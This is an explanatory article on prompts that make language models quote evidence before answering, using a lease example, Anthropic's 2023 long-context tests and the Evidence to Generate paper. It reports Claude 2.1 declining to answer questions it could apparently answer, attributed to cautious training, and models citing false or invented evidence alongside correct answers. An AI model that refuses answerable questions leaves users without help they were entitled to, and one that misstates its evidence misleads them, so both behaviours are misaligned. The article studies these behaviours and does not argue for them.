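# Prompts that ask a language model to extract evidence before answering, and how far they reduce unsupported claims

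## What evidence-extraction prompts ask a model to do

An evidence-extraction prompt is an instruction to a language model to write out the passages or facts in a text that bear on a question, and to base its answer on them. People use such prompts for context-based questions, which the model should answer from a supplied text, such as a contract, a medical record, or a set of search results. A person may paste in this text, called the context, or a system may search a collection and supply the passages it finds, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Whatever the model writes out as evidence is the extracted evidence, and a passage it reproduces word for word is a verbatim quote.

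The aim is to reduce unsupported claims in the answer. A claim is grounded if the context supports it and unsupported otherwise, regardless of whether it is true.

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks, "How much notice do I have to give before I move out?" Clause 14 reads, "The Tenant shall give the Landlord at least 60 days' written notice before vacating the premises." Suppose also that the model tends to answer "30 days" because that period is common in the leases and legal guides in its training text. Papers call a model's knowledge from training "parametric knowledge", after its parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

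### Three errors

The answer "30 days" contradicts the lease. The answer "60 days, by registered post" gives the right period but adds a requirement that the lease does not contain. An answer can also be true but unsupported. If the lease had no clause 14, and local law set a period of 30 days wherever a lease doesn't specify one, "30 days" would be true even though nothing in the lease supports it. That answer would be enough for a tenant who only wants to know when to write to the landlord, but a clerk using it to record what a thousand leases contain would enter a clause that does not exist.

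The vocabulary for these errors comes from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used "intrinsic hallucination" for content that misrepresents the document and "extrinsic hallucination" for content that the reader cannot infer from it. A "factual hallucination" is information that is correct but absent from the document. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. These distinctions are still in use, though the rates are out of date and the systems were small by later standards.

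The use of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" has changed, though. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) keeps the older sense, in which extrinsic content is what the source neither supports nor contradicts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the training data and "intrinsic" for content that contradicts the input or goes beyond it. The registered post in the tenant's answer can therefore be extrinsic under the survey's definition but intrinsic under that of *HalluLens*.

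Whether an answer is true is separate from whether the context supports it. In one of Bang and colleagues' examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a model that has read it answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document. It is simpler to speak of contradictions, additions and true but unsupported answers, and to keep "hallucination" for fabricated content presented as fact.

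### Four forms of the prompt

With direct answering, the model receives only the lease and the question. An evidence-extraction prompt adds an instruction to quote evidence from the lease. The four main forms of this prompt differ in when the quote appears and in what text the model still has available when it answers.

The model can quote and then answer, all in one reply:

> Here is my lease: (full text). Copy out, word for word, every sentence that bears on the question below. If there is none, write "No relevant passage". Then answer from the copied sentences only. Question: How much notice do I have to give before I move out?

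A good reply reproduces clause 14 and then gives 60 days. The whole lease stays in the model's input throughout.

Alternatively, a program can split the work into two separate calls to the model. The first asks only for the evidence:

> Here is a lease: (full text). Copy out, word for word, every sentence that bears on this question: How much notice does the tenant have to give before moving out? Do not answer the question.

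The second call leaves the lease out:

> Here are some sentences from a lease: (output of the first call). Using only these, how much notice does the tenant have to give before moving out? If they do not answer the question, write "I don't know".

*RECAST* (2026) uses a current version of this design. Its answering model receives the task, the evidence and a description of the source, and must return exactly "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. The evidence can include computed values, so it is not always quoted from the source.

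A prompt can also ask for an answer with quotes attached:

> Here is my lease: (full text). How much notice do I have to give before I move out? After each statement in your answer, quote the sentence of the lease that supports it.

The last form puts the answer first and the search for quotes afterwards:

> Here is my lease: (full text). How much notice do I have to give before I move out? After you answer, look for a sentence in the lease that supports each claim, and delete any claim you can't find support for.

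Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of the company's Claude models, recommends versions of both quoting first and checking afterwards.

Evidence extraction differs from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write reasoning steps before its answer but does not require the steps to come from the context. For example, "Most leases ask for a month, so the tenant probably owes 30 days" is a chain of thought that contains no evidence from the lease.

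Prompting is the usual way to get evidence out of a model. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on what they call evidence-based text generation, in which a model's output explicitly refers to its sources. Prompting appeared in 78% of the papers and training in 45%, with some papers using both. Quoting evidence was a goal in 13% of the papers, while citing it was a goal in 75%. The evidence was more often a whole document or a paragraph than a single sentence. The search dates from February 2025, so these percentages mostly describe work from 2023 and 2024. They show how often researchers tried each approach, not how well it worked.

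### What the answer depends on

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the part of the reply it has already written. Once the model has copied clause 14, the clause is part of the input for every later token, and this is the only way an extraction step could change an answer.

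Some notation makes the differences between the forms exact. Let c be the context (the lease), q the question together with the instructions, e the extracted evidence and a the answer. The expression p(x | y) is the probability that the model writes x when y stands before it. Direct answering is then

p(a | c, q).

If the model extracts evidence and answers with the document still visible, the probability that it writes a particular piece of evidence followed by a particular answer is

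p(e | c, q) · p(a | e, c, q).

If a program removes the document before the answer, the probability becomes

p(e | c, q) · p(a | e, q).

The overall probability of "60 days" under either kind of extraction is the sum of the product over every e the model might have written.

The product with c in both factors is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any text that a model writes before its answer, including a chain of thought, so it doesn't restrict how the model answers. The product without c in the last factor assumes that, given the evidence and the question, the rest of the lease has no further influence on the answer. Telling the model to use "the copied sentences only" is an attempt to meet this assumption, while deleting the lease guarantees that it holds.

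Suppose that clause 22 lets a tenant leave on 30 days' notice after a job transfer, but the model copies out only clause 14. If the model can still see the lease when it answers, it may mention the exception anyway. That would be correct and useful, but the tenant would see no supporting quote. The model may also answer just "30 days", and nobody could tell from the reply whether the figure came from a misreading of clause 22 or from training. If the lease has been removed, the model cannot use clause 22, so it answers "60 days" from clause 14 alone and the tenant never learns about the exception. Removing the document therefore helps only if extraction misses few enough relevant passages, and the break-even point can be calculated.

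Even then, the answer can also draw on the model's parameters, which affect every p in these expressions although the notation omits them. No prompt can remove them. If the first call returns nothing, the second call contains little more than the question, and the model may well answer "30 days" from its own knowledge. Removing the document limits the answer's sources to the extracted evidence and the model's own knowledge. If the document stays, the model can also use passages it did not extract.

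*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that selects verbatim spans from the source documents, groups them into a plan, and writes one sentence per group. The paper's formula for the last step maximizes the probability of the next sentence given only the earlier sentences and the selected spans. In the prompts, however, the spans were marked inside the documents, which were cut off only after the last marked span, so the model could still read the surrounding text and sometimes used it. Human annotators rated 109 of the generated summary sentences as not fully supported by their spans, and the missing details often appeared in the same source sentence or an adjacent one. In the lease example, an answer with this problem would quote clause 14 but include a detail from clause 15.

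The position of the quote matters as much as the presence of the document. In an answer-first prompt, the draft answer has probability p(a | c, q), the same as in direct answering. A later quote can only lead the model to delete or rewrite parts of that draft. Attaching a quote to each statement is a mixed case, because the model writes the first statement before any quote but writes later statements after the earlier quotes.

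Both kinds of extraction share the factor p(e | c, q), which is ordinary text generation, so nothing forces the "quote" to exist in the source. A model that leans towards 30 days could write out a clause 14 with "30" in it. Software can catch this by searching the source for the quoted string, although a match does not show that the quote supports the answer. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes such a check for a system that extracts parents' concerns from interview transcripts. A quote passes if it appears in the transcript after the program removes spaces and standardizes variant forms of the same character. The prompt asked for concerns in the parent's own words but did not demand exact copying. The check passed 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotes and 46.9% of GPT-5.4's, or 59.4% of GPT-5.4's when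 it also ignored punctuation. The ranking means little because there were only ten transcripts, but the spread is still a good reason to write "word for word" into the prompt.

### Five hypotheses about why extraction might help

There are five main reasons to expect a benefit. Each is a separate hypothesis, so an experiment can support one without testing the others.

The simplest explanation is that extraction helps the model find the passage. A direct question lets the model go straight to a number, whereas an instruction to copy out the relevant sentences makes locating clause 14 a task in itself. However, a model can answer correctly without choosing the right facts, or choose the right facts and still answer wrongly, so a rise in correct answers alone doesn't show that the model finds the passage more often. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025)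 treat direct-answer and supporting-facts-first prompts as different framings of one task, and they score the answer and the choice of facts separately.

Extraction might also help by bringing the relevant passage close to the answer, since earlier models used information in the middle of a long context less reliably. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was at the beginning or end and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% with only the right document and 56.1% with no documents. With 20 or 30 documents, its accuracy in the worst positions was lower than with none. *HELMET* (2024) extended such tests to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent part of the context.

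This weakness is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed school mathematics problems in the middle or at the end of long filler text and tested nine models. With worked solutions to other problems as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end of a 64,000-token context and 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, still scored 32 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end, while the other three newer models stayed within 6 points of their end-position scores. With unanswered questions as filler, all four newer models scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle, depending on the model and the context length. They then kept the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their end-position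 accuracy, but at 64,000 tokens it did so for only two of the four models tested.

This is encouraging for extraction, which also puts a copy of something important near the end. But the experimenters supplied the copy themselves, and they copied the problem to solve, not a piece of evidence. A model that has to copy clause 14 from the middle of a long lease must first find it there, and the position effect may interfere with that step. Zhang and colleagues call the added copy a diagnostic, not a practical fix, because it changes recency, repetition and prominence at once.

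Another hypothesis is that the copied passage outweighs knowledge from training. If "60 days" is written one line above, a model used to answering "30 days" should be less likely to do so. This is plausible given how generation works, but the presence of a quote does not prove it. An answer has evidence dependence, which papers often call faithfulness, if it would change when the extracted evidence changed. One can test for this by editing the copied clause to read "90 days" and checking whether the answer changes to match.

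Extraction might also prompt abstention, which means declining to answer because the context lacks the answer. If clause 14 is missing and the model has just written "No relevant passage", then "the lease does not specify a period" is a more natural continuation than "30 days". The possible gain depends on how often models invent answers in the first place, and two studies from 2026 found very different rates. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models with questions about people, things and details that the supplied documents did not contain. The lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%, with 32,000 tokens of documents. At 200,000 tokens, every model he tested exceeded 10%. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about facts missing from an invented encyclopedia. He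 recorded no fabrication across 5,760 such questions.

The models, documents and questions all differed, so the gap has no single explanation. Neither study isolates the effect of an extraction step. Eliav varied the format and length of the context, and Roig varied context length, sampling temperature and hardware. An extraction prompt may have no fabrication to prevent in models like those Eliav tested. Outright refusals did increase in his tests, from zero to between 79% and 90% near the models' context limits, and an extra invitation to abstain could conceivably make that worse. Roig also found that skill at locating facts and resistance to inventing them are distinct. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 235B-A22B answered about 90% of all questions correctly but still fabricated on more than 20% of the questions about missing facts. A prompt that helps a model find a clause in a lease may therefore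 do nothing to stop it inventing a clause the lease doesn't contain.

The remaining hypothesis is that quotes help the reader check the answer. A tenant who sees clause 14 quoted can find it in the lease in seconds, even if the quote had no effect on the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they timed annotators checking whether citations supported generated text. Compared with a method that cites whole documents, one that cites short selected spans cut the average checking time from 47 to 22 seconds for summaries and from 59 to 35 seconds for answers to questions. The share of sentences that annotators found fully supported by their citations rose from 87.6% to 94.4% for the answers but fell from 89.3% to 79.9% for the summaries. A short quote also leaves out the rest of the document, so a tenant who confirms that clause 14 is genuine may never read clause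 22.

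## Anthropic's tests of quoting before answering

In late 2023 Anthropic published two experiments that prompted a Claude model to quote from a long document before answering. Scores rose in both, but probably for different reasons. In the September experiment, quoting helped Claude pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. In the December experiment, changing the opening words of Claude's reply seems mainly to have stopped it from declining to answer.

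### The multiple-choice experiment

*Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (Anthropic, 2023) describes the September experiment. The test needed a long text that Claude could not already know, so Anthropic's staff chose a government document dated 13 July 2023, after Claude's training data ended. They released their code as a notebook, a file that mixes code with commentary. A Chinese translation of the notebook, *实验性测试 Claude 的长上下文问答能力*, links to the document, which is that day's issue of the *Federal Register*, the journal in which United States agencies publish rules and notices.

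The code split the issue into sections, roughly one per notice, and kept the 88 that were between 200 and 5,000 tokens long. Two served as examples of how to write questions. For each of the other 86, Claude Instant 1.2, a smaller and faster model than Claude 2, wrote five questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, for a total of 430 questions.

Anthropic's prompt for generating the questions asked for highly detailed wrong answers, because the model otherwise made the right answer more detailed than the wrong ones. The prompt also required each question to identify its source, since "this notice" would make no sense once the notice sat among dozens of others. In one sample question, about the publication date of "the notice about additional in-season actions for fisheries", the wording makes the right section easy to find. A tenant who asks "How much notice do I have to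 give before I move out?" doesn't identify clause 14 in this way, so the search in this experiment was probably easier than in many real documents.

Anthropic ran two controls before the main test. When Claude Instant saw only the section that a question came from, it answered 387 of the 430 questions correctly, or 90%. Anthropic discarded the other 43, since a question that the model gets wrong even when given only the relevant section can't be used to measure the effect of a long document. Some of the 43 asked the model to count things, and in some cases the answer marked as correct was wrong. When Claude Instant saw an unrelated section instead, it was right 34% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. In the translated notebook's run, it answered 155 of 430 correctly, or 36%. General knowledge and clues in the wording of the options probably explain the excess.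 The code did not filter out the questions that the model had guessed correctly, so a model could have scored about a third on the main test without finding the right section.

For each of the 387 remaining questions, the code built a separate long document. It shuffled the other sections, joined them up to a set length, and placed the relevant section at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Anthropic gives the lengths inconsistently, as roughly 75,000 and 90,000 tokens in one passage and as 70,000 and 95,000 in another. The second pair matches the code, which has a default of 70,000 and a comment that 95,000 also works. When the relevant section should come first, the version of the code in the translated notebook inserts it twice in a row, apparently by mistake. This may have made those questions slightly easier, but comparisons between prompts are still fair because every prompt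 received the same documents.

Anthropic tried four prompting strategies:

- the question alone;
- the question after two solved general-knowledge questions, about the first US president and the boiling point of water;
- the question after two solved questions about other sections of the same document;
- the question after five solved questions of that kind.

Anthropic tested each strategy with and without an instruction to quote. The instruction told the model to "Pull 2-3 relevant quotes from the record that pertain to the question", write them in a marked-off space called a scratchpad, and then choose an answer. This is the quote-then-answer form of the prompt, with the whole document still in the model's input. Anthropic ran Claude Instant on all 48 combinations of the four strategies, with and without quoting, at three positions and two lengths. It tested Claude 2 only with the question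 alone and with the strategy that had worked best for Claude Instant.

The code graded only the letter the model chose, so a correct answer counted even if the model had invented the quote. Every question had its answer in the document, and no option let the model say that the answer was missing. The experiment therefore measured how often the model answered correctly. It could not show whether quoting reduces unsupported claims, or what the model does when the document doesn't contain the answer.

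### Where quoting helped, and by how much

Anthropic found that quoting before answering improved accuracy in every comparison but slightly slowed responses. Example questions with answers about the same document also helped, and five helped more than two. General-knowledge examples made little or no difference.

The comparison with the question-only prompt is not quite fair, though. In the translated notebook, the code for that prompt also writes the start of Claude's reply, "Based on the government record provided, the correct answer to the question is:", which leaves Claude little to do but name an option. The quoting prompt has no such opening, so Claude could write other text before choosing. Some of the gain may have come from this difference.

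The prompts with solved examples are a better test because neither version supplies an opening. With two or five examples from the same document, the quoting prompt differs from the plain one essentially by a single instruction, and quoting still helped, so the opening can't be the whole explanation. But no version asked Claude to reason in the scratchpad without quoting, so it is unclear whether the gain came from writing out evidence or from writing anything relevant.

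When the prompt included examples and a scratchpad, accuracy rose substantially for passages at the beginning and in the middle of the document, but it could fall for passages at the end. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the solved examples, which come between the document and the question, put the relevant passage further from where the model answers. This fits the idea that extraction helps by bringing a distant passage closer, because a passage that is already close has little to gain. The examples, rather than the quotes, may have caused the loss at the end, which would explain how quoting could help in every comparison even though accuracy there sometimes fell. Averaging over the three positions could also hide such a loss.

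Anthropic considered the loss a minor concern because only a small fraction of a long document is at its very end. That is reasonable when questions are spread evenly over a text, but less so for a contract with its special conditions on the last page.

Anthropic discusses only one pair of scores in detail, those of Claude 2, which rose from 0.939 to 0.961. Its error rate fell by 36%, from 6.1% to 3.9%. But the higher-scoring prompt added solved examples as well as quoting, so the gain cannot be credited to quoting alone.

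The difference could be chance if each score comes from one pass through the 387 questions, because it would then amount to only eight or nine answers. If each score pools the three positions, the difference is about 25 answers and less likely to be chance.

Anthropic ran most of the experiment on Claude Instant because Claude 2 already recalled information from long documents very well, which made improvements harder to see. This problem grows as models improve. A model that already answers 99% of such questions correctly can gain at most one percentage point in accuracy from quoting, even if quoting improves how it uses evidence.

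### An opening sentence for Claude 2.1

Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, could take in 200,000 tokens, about 150,000 words. Greg Kamradt independently gave it a "needle in a haystack" test, which hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. Its recall dropped sharply above about 90,000 tokens, especially for sentences in the middle and lower parts of the text, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*.

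Anthropic responded with its own tests. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, a post by the programmer Simon Willison on 6 December 2023, notes the main result, which was that adding the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" at the start of Claude's reply raised its score from 27% to 98%. The developer's program wrote these words and the model continued from there, a technique known as prefilling.

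The hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The surrounding text was Paul Graham's essays, largely about startups. The question was "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims* quotes passages from Anthropic's account in which Claude often replied that the essay did not give a definitive answer.

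There are two ways to read the jump to 98%. The added words may have helped Claude find the sentence, or they may have stopped it from declining to use a sentence it could find anyway. A little arithmetic shows why the score cannot settle this. Let r be the share of questions that the model declines and s the share of its remaining answers that are correct. Then

score = (1 − r) · s.

The added words may have cut r from about 72% to zero while s stayed at 98%, or raised s from 27% to 98% while r stayed at zero. Many combinations in between would give the same two scores.

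The replies show that Claude sometimes declined to answer, but not why. A model that had missed the sentence would also reply that the essay contains no answer. AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* describes a more useful comparison, in which Claude 2.1 did not have the same trouble when the question concerned a sentence that belonged naturally in the document. If the difficulty had been finding one sentence in a long text, a sentence that belonged there should have been at least as hard to find as one about sandwiches among essays on startups.

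Claude 2.1's training also makes it plausible that the model was declining to answer. Anthropic trained it partly on data meant to reduce inaccuracies, including by teaching it not to answer when a document lacks enough information to justify an answer. The *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* reports that, in early internal tests with questions about long documents, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers and was three to four times less likely to conclude wrongly that a document supported a claim. Anthropic believed that the training also made the model less likely to answer from an out-of-place sentence. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the poor needle score was a side effect of training the model to be cautious.

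Some evidence suggests instead that the model had trouble finding the sentence. Kamradt's results varied with the length of the text and the position of the sentence, and it isn't obvious why reluctance to answer would depend on position. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports that the added words also improved answers based on sentences that did belong in the document. Better searching would explain that improvement, but so would a reduction in any remaining reluctance. Anthropic combines the two explanations, writing that the prompt "overrides Claude's reluctance to answer based on a single sentence" by directing the model to look for relevant sentences first.

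Anthropic's later wording is less ambiguous. For the needle tests in its *Model Card Claude 3*, which covers the models of early 2024, the company added an almost identical opening because it "improves recall by reducing refusals". These tests used 30 different pairs of sentence and question, and two collections of background text instead of one. On average, Claude 3 Opus recalled the sentence 99.4% of the time and Claude 2.1 94.5%. The card gives no scores without the opening, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

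Fewer refusals probably account for most of the jump to 98%. One could test this by prefilling an opening that commits the model to an answer without asking for a quote, such as "According to the essay, the most fun thing to do in San Francisco is". If that raised the score just as much, the quote would have added nothing to the score.

### When declining is the right answer

The higher score may not have been an improvement. flyingpenguin objected that the best thing to do in a city is not necessarily the most fun, so Claude had reason to say that the text gave no definitive answer. Strictly speaking, this is correct. The test scored "The most fun thing to do is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" as a success, although the answer goes beyond what the sentence supports. Most people who asked the question would still want to hear about the sandwich, so a good reply would quote the sentence and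 mention that it uses the word "best".

Quoting makes it easier for a model to give readers both the evidence and a reason to doubt it. Anthropic reproduces a reply in which Claude 3 Opus answered a question about pizza toppings by quoting a planted sentence that recommended figs, prosciutto and goat cheese. The model added that the sentence seemed out of place among documents about programming and startups, and that someone might have inserted it as a joke or a test.

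The more serious risk arises when the document contains no relevant sentence. The words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" imply that there is one. If the tenant's lease had no clause on notice, a model continuing from those words would probably copy an irrelevant clause or invent one. The Claude 3 tests could not reveal this problem because every document contained a planted answer. A user in *Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, similarly warned at the time that starting the reply for the model can lead to hallucinations.

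Quoting first can also lead the model to decline to answer. An Anthropic tutorial, which Willison quotes on his weblog, uses the question of how many subscribers the company Matterport had on 31 May 2020. The prompt instructs Claude to extract the most relevant quote and then consider whether it answers the question. Claude concluded that the quote did not. This single teaching example cannot show how often the method works.

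The opening for Claude 2.1 implies that a relevant sentence exists, while the tutorial's prompt lets the model conclude that its best quote is not good enough. An evidence-extraction prompt can therefore make abstention more or less likely, depending on its wording. Wording that allows for finding nothing is better for reducing unsupported claims, though stricter instructions can also reduce the number of correct answers.

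### Anthropic's guidance in late 2026

Developers can no longer use the Claude 2.1 technique on most current Claude models. Anthropic once recommended prefilling widely, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* said that a few prefilled sentences could vastly improve performance. But according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, requests that end with a partly written reply return an error starting with the Claude 4.6 models. Earlier models still accept such requests, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only one of them among the current models the guide covers.

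A user can still ask Claude to begin its reply with the same sentence. The Decoder reported in 2023 that this should have a similar effect. Asking is less reliable than prefilling the sentence, because Claude is likely but not certain to write it.

For long documents, Anthropic still recommends asking Claude to quote the relevant parts before it carries out the task. In its guide's example, a prompt for a doctor's assistant, Claude must first quote from a patient's records and appointment history and then give diagnostic information based on those quotes. This advice is among the guide's recommendations for inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, about 15,000 words. The guide also recommends putting the documents near the top of the prompt, above the question and instructions.

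Anthropic's separate guide to reducing hallucinations has a stricter version, also for documents of more than 20,000 tokens. In its example, Anthropic asks Claude to review a privacy policy by first extracting exact quotes, or writing "No relevant quotes found." if there are none. Claude must then analyse the policy, referring to the quotes by number, and is told to "Only base your analysis on the extracted quotes." The doctor's-assistant prompt doesn't require exact wording or tell Claude what to write if it finds no quotes, so the privacy-policy prompt is the better model for anyone worried about unsupported claims. Both prompts leave the full document in Claude's input.

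Much of this advice is older than the models it now covers. When the Claude 3 models were current, Anthropic's *Long context window tips* suggested that Claude should answer only if it found relevant quotes, and should otherwise write "No relevant quotes". That guide singled out documents of 30,000 tokens or more as needing careful structure. The shortest documents in the September 2023 experiment were about 70,000 tokens long, so it can't be the basis for either threshold. Documents below both thresholds, such as most residential leases, fall outside the recommendation, but the experiments don't show that quoting would be useless for them.

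Anthropic's two current guides give different reasons for quoting. *Prompting best practices* says that it helps Claude focus on the relevant content and ignore the rest. The September 2023 experiment offers some support for this, at least for two old models and questions that named their source. The guide to hallucinations says that quotes ground the response in the actual text and so reduce hallucinations, but neither 2023 experiment measured this effect.

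Neither guide gives a figure for the effect of quoting on a current model. An earlier version, Anthropic's *Long context tips*, reported that putting the question at the end of the prompt improved response quality by "up to 30%" in tests. A reader could easily mistake this for the effect of quoting. The current guide no longer includes the figure.

The 2023 results would be hard to apply to the newest models. Several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, have a feature called thinking that is always on and lets the model work through a problem in a separate block of text before it replies. Claude can skip this step on easy questions, but when it thinks, it may pick out the relevant passages even if the prompt never mentions quotes. In that case, a prompt without a quoting instruction differs from direct answering in 2023, when the code for the plainest prompt limited Claude's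 reply to little more than a letter. Anthropic advises developers to run their own tests before they apply a technique measured on one model to another.

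## Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate

*Evidence to Generate (E2G)* (Parvez, 2024) compared quoting with ordinary written reasoning on eight sets of questions, which Anthropic did not do. Its prompts, which ask for an answer "with evidence and explanation", scored about four percentage points higher than chain-of-thought prompting on the two largest sets. The differences on the other sets were mostly smaller, and one model did worse on long answers. The abstract leads with a much larger gain on logic problems, but that gain compares scores from two different sets of questions.

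The paper dates from January 2024. The version for a May 2025 workshop, *Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate*, gives the one-step prompt its own name, Chain of Evidences. Evidence to Generate is the two-step procedure that builds on it.

### One instruction, used once or twice

Chain of Evidences takes a single call to the model. The prompt describes the task, supplies the document and the question, and adds "Generate the answer with evidence and explanation". For the tenant's question it would look something like this:

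> You are a question-answering agent. Use the context to give a short answer. Generate the answer with evidence and explanation. Context: (full text of the lease). Question: How much notice do I have to give before I move out?

A longer wording for problems that need arithmetic or logic starts with "Think step by step with evidence and explanation" and asks for both an answer and step-by-step reasoning. Parvez added it because the short wording caused new errors on steps that no document would spell out, such as inferring that a person with an earlier birth date is older.

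Evidence to Generate adds a second call with the same instruction. A program replaces the document with the evidence from the first reply, so the model now sees clause 14 and the question but not the rest of the lease. This is meant to make answering easier, since the model works from a few relevant statements instead of a long text. The model's second answer is the final one.

What the second call receives depends on the task:

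- Normally, it receives the evidence alone.
- If the question has several parts, such as where the Winter Olympics are and when they start, it receives the evidence plus the original document, because the evidence may cover only one part.
- If the task calls for a long answer, it receives the draft answer from the first call, because the evidence is usually too brief to expand.

Parvez recommends both calls for texts of more than about 200 words and suggests that the first may be enough for shorter ones. Only the evidence-alone setting tests whether the evidence is sufficient, because the model answers without the document. In the long-answer setting, the model revises its draft without the document or the evidence, so it has nothing to check the draft against.

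Neither wording requires a verbatim quote. Asking for "evidence and explanation" encourages the model to mix what the text states with its own conclusions. In answering the tenant, the model could give "The lease requires 60 days' notice, so the tenant must give 60 days" as evidence, and the second call would then only have to copy the conclusion.

Parvez also tried dividing the work further on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two documents. One prompt rewrote the sentences so that each made sense alone, another ranked them by relevance, and a third answered from the ranked sentences. This scored about 10 points lower than his own method. The sentences were ranked without regard to how the answer would combine them, so for a question about two people, everything about one of them might come first. This is a good reason to give the extraction step the full question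 and its purpose.

### Answer first, evidence second

In Evidence to Generate, the first call seems to produce the answer before the evidence, although the name suggests the reverse. Parvez describes the order as "answer-reasoning". His appendix reproduces raw replies to two logic problems, and in both the answer field comes before the field for reasoning and evidence. For other tasks the appendix prints the reasoning above the answer, but those entries look like edited excerpts, so they are not conclusive.

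As in any answer-first prompt, the evidence comes too late to influence the draft. The wording of the prompt still can, because a request for evidence may change which answer the model starts with. In the notation used earlier, with a₀ for the draft answer, adding a second call that receives only the evidence gives the probability

p(a₀ | c, q) · p(e | a₀, c, q) · p(a | e, q).

The final answer now follows the evidence, but the model wrote that evidence after committing to a draft answer. A model that drafts "30 days" for the tenant may then find or invent a passage that justifies 30 days, and the second call would see only that passage.

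One of the raw replies shows that a correct answer can come with false evidence. The task is to find a valid order for recording seven albums, F to M, and one rule puts F second. With the long wording, the model picked the right option. In its evidence, it then rejected another option "because F is not in the second position", although F is second in that option, and rejected a third because G comes immediately after H, which is not true of any of the four options. The answer still counted as fully correct.

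The chain-of-thought replies that Parvez prints for the same two problems also begin with the answer, whereas ordinary chain-of-thought prompting puts the reasoning first. If his other baselines also began with the answer, they were weaker than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and some of the gains below may come from the weaker baselines.

### Scores against chain-of-thought prompting

The table gives the main results. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference.

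| Test | Model | Measure | Questions | Chain-of-thought | Evidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ChatGPT | exact match | about 7,410 | 43.4 | 47.1 |
| FEVER | ChatGPT | accuracy | about 10,100 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| TriviaQA | ChatGPT | exact match | 1,500 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| Natural Questions | ChatGPT | exact match | 500 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| DROP (arithmetic) | GPT-4 | exact match | 500 | 56.2 | 56.4 |
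| Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) | ChatGPT | F1 | 500 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| ELI5 (long answers) | ChatGPT | F1 | 300 | 27.0 | 25.1 |
| LogiQA (logic) | PaLM 2 | accuracy | 651 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| LogiQA (logic) | GPT-4 | accuracy | 179 and 651 | 38.6 | 53.8 |

HotpotQA and FEVER provide the best support for the method. Each HotpotQA question came with two relevant documents and eight irrelevant ones, which makes it a fair test of whether a model can pick out evidence. Both samples are large enough that a four-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the evidence prompts used two model calls to reach an answer, while the chain-of-thought prompt used one. Parvez writes that running chain-of-thought twice helps only slightly, but the results tables don't include that comparison.

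In FEVER, the model must label a claim as supported or refuted by passages from Wikipedia, with no option for claims that the passages do not settle. One claim in the appendix is that a punk band called The Times exists. The model judged this claim supported with the chain-of-thought prompt and refuted with the evidence prompt. The reference label is "refuted". Extraction cannot explain the difference, because the model cited the same fact under both prompts, that The Times are a British indie band. That fact does not refute the claim either, since an indie band can play punk. The evidence prompt may have gained points on FEVER by making the model quicker to reject claims that the text does not state outright.

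On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the evidence prompt at first scored 41.6, the same as chain-of-thought. Parvez noticed that many questions had several correct names as answers and that the model often gave only some of them, so he added the original documents to the second call. A further variant added them only for questions that began with a question word or a verb such as "is" or "did". The final gain of 1.2 points is six questions out of 500, and he does not describe testing the revised rule on new questions.

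ChatGPT scored lower with the evidence prompt on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, because its answers ran to under 100 words, compared with about 130 in the reference answers, so there were fewer words to match. The lower score doesn't show whether the answers contained more unsupported claims, and shorter answers might well contain fewer. PaLM 2, a Google model, improved on the same task from 15.3 to 17.4.

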